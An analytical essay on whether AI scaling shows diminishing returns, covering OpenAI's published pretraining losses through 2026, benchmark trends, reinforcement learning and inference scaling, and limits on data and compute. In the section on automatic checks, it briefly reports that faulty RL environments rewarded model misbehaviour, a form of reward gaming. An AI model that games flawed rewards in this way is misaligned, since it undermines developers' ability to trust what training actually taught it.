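Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied publicly that "there is no wall". Neither he nor the reports gave Orion's loss, its training budget or a forecast, so outsiders could not tell whether Orion had fallen short of the scaling curve or only of people's expectations.

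### GPT-4.5, a larger base model

In February 2025 OpenAI released Orion under the name GPT-4.5. It was a fairly clean public test of pretraining, because OpenAI had made the model larger without training it to reason at length before answering. The AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* estimates that GPT-4.5 is probably about five times as large as GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time.

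According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the developers judged GPT-4.5 mainly by its loss on internal code, as they had GPT-4. They distrusted public benchmarks because a model trained on most of the internet has often seen the questions or close copies of them.

OpenAI's announcement included benchmark scores comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained to reason. Two of the benchmarks were GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics contest for school students.

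| Model | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 71.4% | 36.7% |
| o3-mini, at high effort | 79.7% | 87.3% |

GPT-4.5 was much better than GPT-4o on both tests, but the small reasoning model beat it on both, by a wide margin in mathematics. GPT-4.5 also cost developers 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token. A customer could reasonably find it disappointing even if it predicted text as well as expected from the scaling law.

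The losses that OpenAI published in 2026 are better evidence. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4.5 has about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a model from the period in 2026 when OpenAI's pretraining was improving again. GPT-4.5 was therefore better at predicting code than GPT-4 or the smaller models that OpenAI released through the rest of 2025. Making the base model larger still worked in early 2025, when many people concluded that it had stopped working. The published losses do not show whether it worked as well as OpenAI had forecast.

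### GPT-5, more skill from a similar base

After the large jumps in computation from GPT-2 to GPT-4, many people expected GPT-5 to be the next big step in pretraining. Before its release, forecasters at the AI Futures Project were less sure. They thought OpenAI might instead give GPT-4.5 more post-training, either directly or after distilling it, which means training a smaller model to imitate it. They thought a still larger base model would be significantly harder to build.

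OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the announcement from August of that year, contains no figures on pretraining. It does report large gains in skill:

- GPT-5 scored 94.6% on the 2025 version of AIME without tools.
- It scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.
- When it reasoned before answering, its responses were about 80% less likely to contain a factual error than those of o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model.
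- It outperformed o3 while writing 50% to 80% fewer tokens.

The last result means that where o3 wrote 10,000 tokens to solve a problem, GPT-5 would need only 2,000 to 5,000.

Better pretraining probably contributed little to these gains. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released later in 2025, has nearly the same loss as GPT-4, so GPT-5 is unlikely to have had a much better base model. GPT-5's successes and shortcomings are therefore both weak evidence about whether scaling base models still worked, although people who were underwhelmed by it often cited it as evidence that scaling had failed.

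### The losses of 13 OpenAI models

Pachocki published the losses in November 2026 because he wanted AI companies to agree on shared safety measures, and he acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood. All 13 losses come from one fixed set of OpenAI's own code. Two summaries of his post, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) and *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026), give the same approximate values for three of the losses. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the true next token.

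| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the true token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Unnamed model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability would be about 50%. These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's 1.94 mainly because code is more predictable than web text, so the two scales are not comparable.

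At METR, Cotra, Denain and their co-author fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out the most recent internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. With only 13 models, the ratio depends on how one draws the lines. METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

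The first line also doesn't show how uneven progress was before 2026. GPT-4's loss is 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, a fall that would take more than three and a half years at the average rate of 0.022 a year, but OpenAI released the two models only months apart. The average combines that quick early fall with almost three years in which OpenAI's base models barely improved, apart from GPT-4.5. Sutskever's statement that results had plateaued was therefore fairly accurate for OpenAI's main series of models.

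If the faster rate continued, the loss would fall from 0.76 to the middle of Pachocki's range in a little over five months. At the earlier rate, it would take more than three years. But a straight line is a poor long-term forecast because it would eventually pass below any floor on the loss.

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, also led the 2020 work on scaling laws. Techkoll reports that METR finds Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test data, so the two curves can't show which had the better model. Their shapes are still relevant to the exhaustion problem, because if pretraining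 had reached a general limit in 2023, Anthropic's loss should have levelled off too.

### Whether the measurements are misleading

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart does not correct for this change. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4's average loss per token is 0.91, so its total loss is 910. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary might split the same file into 950 tokens. A new model that predicts the file equally well would still have a total loss of 910, but its average would be 910/950, or 0.96. Its total loss would have to be about 5% lower to match GPT-4's published figure.

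An uncorrected tokenizer change would therefore make the years after GPT-4 look flatter than they were. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again, to one that splits code into more pieces.

OpenAI also admits that its set of test code is small. It tests every model on the same code, so an unusual sample would tend to raise or lower all 13 losses together. The sample could still exaggerate the improvement if it contained a lot of the kind of code that newer models had become good at.

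Ord's more specific objection is that developers now emphasize code more in training. Loss measured on code could then fall quickly while prediction of other text improved slowly. Raschka, who considers the chart good evidence that pretraining has not plateaued, also mentions the proportion of code in the training data among the unglamorous choices that can produce gains.

Ivanov tested this objection on 19 models with public weights, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured their losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, using only material from after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for their different tokenizers. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated. Models that predicted code well usually predicted the other material well too, so a special emphasis on code made little difference in this group. Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models,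 whose training data may have changed more sharply.

This and the milder bend in Anthropic's curve make it likely that pretraining sped up at OpenAI in 2026, though the factor of seven is much less certain.

### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so judging returns to scale from it also requires knowing how much computation produced the fall in loss. The table below starts from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 and applies the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, under which loss falls as C^−0.05, where C is training computation. The table is only a rough guide, because they fitted the law to web text and left out the floor below which loss cannot fall.

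| Growth in training computation since GPT-4 | Loss the law predicts | What a measured loss of 0.76 would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.84 | Better than the curve |
| 40 times | 0.76 | On the curve |
| 1,000 times | 0.64 | A large shortfall |

More computation alone could thus account for the whole fall, since 40 times is less than the roughly 70-fold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Better algorithms could also account for it. According to overfeed.news's summary, Pachocki thinks "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests that he gives new methods much of the credit for 2026.

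In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gives a less dramatic account, in which OpenAI was unable to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, near the point where METR's two lines meet. In gw's account, once OpenAI could train larger models again, it could apply all the improvements its researchers had found in the meantime and use the computing capacity it had built up.

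gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. That leaves enough time for one or two further increases in scale, especially if the runs overlapped. gw does not claim that this account is definitely true, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

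Help from AI could also explain the bend, because by 2026 AI systems were doing part of the laboratories' own research. If such help were the main cause, a similar bend should appear at Anthropic, whose models were also strong at programming, but the bend there is milder. The repair account predicts this difference, since Anthropic's loss had not stalled beforehand and so had less to recover. This favours the repair account, though AI could still have sped up research at both companies.

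If OpenAI is catching up, its progress should slow again once it has used its stored improvements and spare capacity. If AI is making research faster, the loss should keep falling quickly, or even speed up, until it approaches the floor. OpenAI's 2027 base models will therefore be better evidence for choosing between these explanations than anything in the present chart.

### Benchmark scores followed a different course

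Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Scores on the index over time look almost like the reverse of OpenAI's loss curve.

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, midway through the period when the loss of OpenAI's base models was nearly flat. The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, began to grow 40% faster that October. The index's trend did not noticeably change when the loss began to fall steeply in 2026.

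| Period | Loss of OpenAI's base models | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to early 2024 | Almost flat | Rose steadily |
| Mid-2024 to late 2025 | Almost flat, except for GPT-4.5 | Rose about twice as fast |
| 2026 | Fell several times as fast as before | No new break |

The earlier acceleration seems solid. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability, then checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. On three of the measures (the index, METR's task lengths and a set of mathematics benchmarks), two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, described the data best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

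The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The researchers suggest that developers had not directed their reinforcement learning at tasks like this. But the researchers had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so they could easily have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did speed up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Progress may have been slower in fields without such checks.

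A break in the trend of the best score across all companies can also come from just one company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, separates the index by company. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Some people attributed Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with research. But OpenAI's scores had sped up similarly before such agents were very useful, so nostalgebraist suspects that each company got a single boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times.

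Anthropic's experience supports this. According to Techkoll, Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised the scores of Anthropic's models on the index but hardly changed their loss.

Reinforcement learning explains why scores could rise while the loss stayed flat, but not why the faster fall in loss had no visible effect on the index in 2026. In a research note on 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason for longer or to check their work. A model can get better at this while its loss barely changes. OpenAI's models have improved through both lower loss and better token use, in proportions that have varied over time. The index reflects both because it lets models use as many tokens as they need.

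The index can rise at a steady rate even when the contribution of one component changes sharply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that better use of tokens added 12 points to the index in 2025 and better prediction, from pretraining, added 2. If they added 6 and 8 points in 2026, the index would rise by 14 points in both years, although the contribution from pretraining had quadrupled.

GPT-5's results fit the first half of this account, since it outperformed o3 with far fewer tokens and its base model was probably not much better than GPT-4. Testing the second half requires giving every model the same low token limit. If the researchers are right, scores under that limit should show a break in 2026. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its full reports. A simpler possibility is that loss and benchmark scores are not linearly related, in which case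 a sudden change in one need not produce a proportional change in the other.

### Which diminishing returns the record supports

OpenAI's base models were well above the floor during the flat years. A later model reached 0.76 on the same code, so at least 0.15 of GPT-4's loss of 0.91 was still reducible. How much further the loss can fall is unknown. If the floor is 0.5, the later model's loss can fall by another 0.26, but if the floor is 0.7, it can fall by only 0.06. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledges in the measure.

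Loss may have fallen less between 2023 and 2025 than scaling laws predicted, but this is unproven. If computation and algorithmic improvements together grew 12-fold a year, the rate Ord uses, they grew roughly 900-fold in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The law of Kaplan and colleagues would then predict a loss of about 0.65 for GPT-5.2, and Hoffmann's exponent with a floor of 0.6 would predict about 0.71. The actual loss was close to 0.91.

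OpenAI probably did not put all that growth into its base models; if it had, this would be an enormous shortfall. GPT-4.5, which was larger, had a lower loss, and according to gw's account, OpenAI failed to complete larger runs. Some of the models in between may also have matched GPT-4 with much less computation, and a chart of loss against time would not show that progress. The flat years are therefore better evidence that OpenAI stopped scaling up its main base models than that scaling stopped working. Failure to complete larger runs is still a practical obstacle, but engineers can fix it, and the losses of 2026 suggest that they did.

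OpenAI's models gained a great deal of skill from 2023 to 2025 without lower loss, so *loss without skill* is the wrong description of that period. It has somewhat more support in 2026, when the loss fell much faster but the index did not rise any faster. However, Pachocki associates a loss of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics, which an index of existing benchmarks may not fully capture. That association was made after the fact, and as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked about the chart, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also contributed to those results.

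Both periods are compatible with diminishing returns along the curve. A loss that falls by 0.156 a year can fit this pattern, though it may look like an escape from diminishing returns. Under Kaplan's law, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take only about 40 times the computation, and lowering it by the same amount again would take roughly another 80 times.

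## Gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 is much more capable. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning (RL), which OpenAI used after pretraining to train o3 to reason at length, and from the far greater computation o3 uses for each answer. Developers can scale up both RL and the computation per answer, but each has its own diminishing returns.

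### Two models with the same loss

Kaplan made the comparison on Anthropic's website, using OpenAI's published losses and scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, singles out GPT-4o, which scores 127, and o3, which scores 149. A Chinese technology blogger, 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, also reports Kaplan's figures for two models in between.

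| Model | Trained to reason at length | Pretraining loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | Yes | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Yes | about 0.90 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a better base model, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o using no better a base model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models rose from 130 to 140 points between versions 3.5 and 3.7, while their loss hardly changed.

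Epoch AI scores o1 at about 143 and o3 at about 147 on its own version of the index, so the two versions are roughly comparable. It finds that the best score among models without this kind of reasoning rises by 6 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 22 points would take more than three and a half years, but OpenAI released GPT-4o and o3 eleven months apart.

OpenAI may have built the two on different base models. The AI Futures Project guesses that the released o3 started from GPT-4.1, which was newer and cheaper than GPT-4o. Better training data could explain a few of the 22 points even at equal loss. The comparison also combines the effects of RL and longer reasoning. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) separates them for an early reasoning model. When that model used no more tokens than its base model, it did somewhat better than the base model. Most of its advantage came from reasoning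 about 30 times as long, which RL had taught it to do productively.

### How reinforcement learning works

In pretraining a model learns to imitate text. In RL it learns from its own attempts at a task. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a typical loop to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics:

1. The model receives 48 problems and writes 16 solutions to each, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning per solution.
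2. A program checks each final answer.
3. The program gives each solution a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The training software compares each reward with the average for that problem. It then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of better-than-average solutions more probable and those of the others less probable.

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions to a problem are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution gets a score of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. RL therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time. If the model solved a problem only once in 10,000 attempts, about one in 625 batches of 16 would contain a success. This is why developers start from a pretrained model.

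The reward also carries little information. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, while in RL it gets a single number for thousands of tokens. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining does.

### Returns to RL, and their ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring how a model's score rises during RL. They found that an S-shaped curve fitted better than a power law:

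R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems that the model solves, R₀ is its starting value, and C is the computation spent on RL. A is the ceiling that R approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one set of comparisons, B was about 2 for the best recipe, which gives these returns:

| RL computation, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the total gain |
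|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.33 | 10% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 10 | 99% |

This curve plateaus, unlike a pretraining power law, under which each tenfold increase in computation removes the same share of the reducible loss. A tenfold increase beyond the last row would add less than 1% of the gain. The curve is also predictable. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000.

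The ceiling depends on the model, the set of problems and the training method, and developers can raise it. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer solutions and larger batches also raised it, although they slowed early progress. A much larger model used a sixth of the RL computation to overtake the 8-billion-parameter model. Many other popular adjustments only helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner.

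Companies often report a straight line instead. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the model's accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps. The middle of an S-curve looks much the same, so a straight line is weak evidence that there is no ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two runs, and both shapes fit almost perfectly. When they nearly doubled the computation, the curve for the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the curve for the model trained on mathematics and programming bent toward a ceiling.

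### What a further jump would cost

Ord compared inference scaling with RL scaling, using charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. On the AIME mathematics contest, using 100 times as much inference computation raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much RL computation raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so Ord estimates that raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL computation. This roughly matches the o3 chart, where the score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

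Ord then estimates how much more RL computation would be needed for a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, for which OpenAI used about 100 times the pretraining computation. Earlier studies suggest that using about 1,000 times the inference computation gives a similar improvement. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, the same jump would take a million times the RL computation.

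At first, RL still offered large gains for little extra computation because developers had used so little on it before. Ord's example starts with RL at 1% of pretraining computation. The table continues his arithmetic, assuming that pretraining computation stays the same.

| Tenfold increase in RL, relative to pretraining | Total training computation multiplies by |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 |
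| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2 |

A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached 100% by July 2025. That October, Ord concluded that developers might manage one more cheap tenfold increase, and that most later gains would have to come from inference.

The cost of the first increases follows from simple arithmetic and is hard to dispute. The factor of a million is much less certain because it rests on a few charts, mostly of one mathematics contest, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the most important pair. A small error in the slope would also change the estimate greatly. If the RL line were two-thirds as steep as the inference line instead of half, the jump would take about 30,000 times the computation.

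Ord's estimate also depends on developers continuing to use similar methods. They have good reason to look for better ones, and experiments by Khatri and colleagues show that the choice of method can change both how fast a model learns and the highest performance it can reach.

Better pretraining can make RL more effective too. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with chess, which takes little enough compute that the researchers could vary both stages. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then used RL to train some of them on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it got every move right. After the same amount of RL, models with lower pretraining loss almost always solved more puzzles, with a rank correlation of up to −0.99. Models that had seen more games also improved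 faster during RL. The researchers found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model they trained on mathematics. If it holds for much larger models, the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 has made its RL more productive than Ord's charts from 2024 and 2025 suggest.

So far there is no sign of the slowdown that might occur if further gains from RL take more compute. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. But better pretraining and longer reasoning could have made up for weaker returns to RL, so this trend does not refute Ord's argument.

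### Three ways to use more computation on an answer

A model can *reason for longer*, writing out intermediate steps that let it try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Accuracy typically rises with the logarithm of the computation used. In Ord's AIME example, the first tenfold increase in computation raises the score from 20% to about 50%, and the second raises it to 80%, a similar gain that requires ten times as much additional computation. Ord finds similar slopes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Other combinations of model and test level off below 80%.

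Developers can also use RL to shorten a model's reasoning. Meta penalised Muse Spark during RL for thinking too long. On AIME, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later improved further by using more tokens again.

A model can also make *many attempts* at the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

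1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 1%, ten attempts give a 10% chance of success, 100 give 63%, and 1,000 make success almost certain.

Returns are much slower on real sets of problems because p varies so much from problem to problem. Cheng and colleagues tested a base model, Qwen3-14B, on a puzzle task called BoxNet. It succeeded on 3.8% of single attempts, and with 1,024 attempts it solved 34% of the puzzles at least once. If p had been 3.8% for every puzzle, it would have solved practically all of them, so its chance of success on most puzzles must have been far lower. Increasing the attempts from 100 to 1,000 mainly helps with problems that the model solves between once in 100 and once in 1,000 tries. If a test has about the same number of problems in each tenfold range of p, each tenfold increase in attempts solves about the same number of new ones, and the total solved again rises in a straight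 line against the logarithm of computation.

Making many attempts at a problem helps only if a person or program can pick out the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A program that recognises the correct answer will find it within ten attempts 97% of the time. Without such a program, a developer might take the most common answer, and after 1,000 attempts that would almost always be the wrong one.

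This approach can require a great deal of computation. The AI Futures Project notes that the version of o3 OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024 made 1,024 attempts at each ARC-AGI task. It used about 100 times as much computation as the version OpenAI released four months later.

*Teams of agents* divide the work or try different approaches at the same time. Meta reports that several Muse Spark agents working in parallel scored higher than one agent that thought for longer, with a similar wait for the user. This saves time but not necessarily computation, because ten agents working for a minute can use as much as one working for ten minutes. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Meta's system and the Kimi K2.5 model's Agent Swarm as part of a wider shift toward training models to direct groups of agents. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which involved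 roughly 10,000 agents, is the most extreme case so far.

### Automatic checks and transfer to other tasks

RL and repeated attempts both depend on a cheap and accurate way to tell good answers from bad ones. Cheng and colleagues' models each produced about 1.6 million solutions in 200 training steps. A computer can check that many answers against a key, or run that many programs against tests, but paying people to grade them would be far too expensive. Fields such as law and management rarely have an answer key.

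A flawed check can be worse than none, because RL strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, says that Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents of misbehaviour.

The economic value of RL therefore depends heavily on whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. The evidence is mixed. Meta found that RL steadily improved Muse Spark on held-out tasks, though its announcement does not make clear how different these were from the training tasks. Cheng and colleagues ran a more demanding test. They trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on programming, planning, general knowledge and other abilities. Both improved at mathematics, but on many of the other tests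 one model got better while the other got worse. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not improve its results on every test.

Cheng and colleagues explain this by supposing that a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that worked in training more likely, including on other tasks that the model treats as similar. This helps if those strategies suit the new task and hurts if they displace the ones it needs. Across 240 questions they examined, Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before RL and 2.66 after.

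The narrowing is also relevant to a dispute about whether RL teaches models anything new. In mathematics, RL usually raised a model's success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems it could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. This suggests that RL made the model more reliable at things it could already do. On BoxNet, however, RL raised both rates for Qwen, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

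After RL, about 13% of Qwen's solutions used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. But 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model could never have used it. The chess experiments are more informative because the researchers could calculate the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. RL can therefore make a nearly unused ability usable, which matters in practice even if the ability was not strictly new.

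### A new axis of scaling, or a sign that the old one was spent?

One reason to see these gains as more scaling is that scores rise with the computation used for RL and inference, at rates developers can measure in advance. Meta lists both with pretraining as three axes along which it scales its models. The gains also fit Sutton's case for search and learning, since making thousands of attempts and keeping the one that passes a test is a simple form of search.

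The opposing view is that companies would not have changed methods if the old one still gave good returns. The best evidence is that o1 and o3 scored higher than the larger GPT-4.5 without improving on GPT-4o's loss. Ord also wrote in 2025 that pretraining had stalled and that RL had allowed the scaling era to continue. On this view, the new methods are also a poor replacement, because RL can improve models only up to a point and works best on tasks that can be checked automatically, while lower loss improved models at almost everything.

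The loss of OpenAI's base models has since fallen much faster, so pretraining was not exhausted. A simpler reason for the change of method is that a developer that has put nearly all its computation into one stage can gain more by putting some into another, even if the first stage still works. Shen and colleagues observed this in their chess models. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of computation to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total computation grew. Pretraining still took most of the computation, and starting RL too early gave poor results.

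Both stages also seem to matter in models with public weights, where Ivanov found that about half of the progress did not depend on lower loss. Pachocki argues that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. If this means that the other methods add little, it is hard to reconcile with o3's 22 points, but it fits the finding that RL works better on a better base model.

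"Brute force" describes inference better than it describes training. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, says the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and often far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Ord puts the pretraining of models in the o3 period at about 10²⁵ operations, so the increase was less than tenfold, far smaller than the steps between early GPT models. Better methods must therefore have contributed a great deal to the training of these models. At inference, a developer can keep the same model and pay for 1,024 attempts instead of one.

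## What happens when data, chips or money grow more slowly

Under a power law, a model's loss keeps falling at a steady rate only if the developer multiplies the inputs by the same factor every year. With Hoffmann's constants, the reducible loss is proportional to C^−0.154, where C is the amount of computation. If computation quadruples each year, the reducible loss falls by about 19% a year and halves in a little over three years. If computation grows by only 50% a year, the reducible loss falls by about 6% a year and takes eleven years to halve.

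Progress slows if a developer adds the same amount of computation each year. A developer that uses one unit in the first year, two in the second, three in the third and so on removes 10% of the reducible loss in the second year but only 1.5% in the eleventh. Forecasters who think that data, chips or money will grow more slowly can therefore expect slower progress even if the scaling law holds.

### Where the growth comes from

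*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) divides recent growth in *effective computation* into three parts. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year. Investment in hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year. Together these have let developers increase the computation in the largest training runs roughly fourfold a year for a decade. Better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year, which has the same effect as tripling the hardware. Multiplied together, the three give growth of about 11-fold a year.

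The table applies the exponent of 0.154 to these rates and shows what remains when one or more of them stops.

| What keeps growing | Effective computation, per year | Reducible loss removed per year | Years to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, investment and algorithms | 11 times | 31% | 1.9 |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 times | 21% | 3.0 |
| Hardware and investment | 3.75 times | 18% | 3.4 |
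| Hardware only | 1.5 times | 6% | 11 |

If investment levelled off, loss would fall about a third more slowly. It would nearly stop falling only if algorithms also stopped improving. The calculation also assumes that developers can find enough text. Under Hoffmann's recipe, if computation grows fourfold each year, the amount of text must roughly double each year.

Datasets have grown faster than that. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, as cited in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), found that training datasets for language models double every eight months, or grow 2.8-fold a year. It also found that training computation doubles every five months, or grows 5.3-fold a year. The recipe would call for only about 2.3 times as much text for that increase. Many developers train small models on more text than the recipe recommends, so they use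 up the supply sooner.

### How much text is left

Early forecasts predicted a text shortage too soon. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. That year, Villalobos's team at Epoch AI revised the forecast, putting the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. They chose a later date because researchers had learned that carefully filtered web pages work as well as edited sources such as books, and that models can usefully read the same text several times. Genewein and colleagues still relied on the revised estimate in 2026.

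A forecast of when training data will run out can be useful even if estimates of the stock span a tenfold range. Datasets that double every eight months grow tenfold in about 27 months, so a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens would last only about that much longer than one of 100 trillion.

At Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a developer using 300 trillion tokens would train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which takes 6 × 1.5 × 10¹³ × 3 × 10¹⁴, or 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. That is 270 times the 10²⁶ operations that most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below. If training compute grew fourfold a year, developers would reach this data limit in about four years. At 200 tokens per parameter, they would reach it in a little over two.

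After the text ran out, developers could still lower the loss by building larger models. In Hoffmann's formula, training on 300 trillion tokens leaves a data term of 0.036, compared with 0.163 for Chinchilla. Larger models would shrink the parameter term, but the loss would never go below 1.73, which is 0.04 above the formula's floor. Most of the reducible loss would already be gone by then. This calculation is only a rough guide, because it assumes a dataset 600 times the size of the largest one in Hoffmann's fit.

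Data is already scarce in languages other than English. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that most languages have several orders of magnitude less text than the largest models need, and many records of human behaviour are similarly scarce.

### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues measured what repeated text is worth. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens, and in some runs the model read its whole dataset as many as 1,500 times. They then replaced D in Hoffmann's formula with the equivalent amount of fresh text:

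D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

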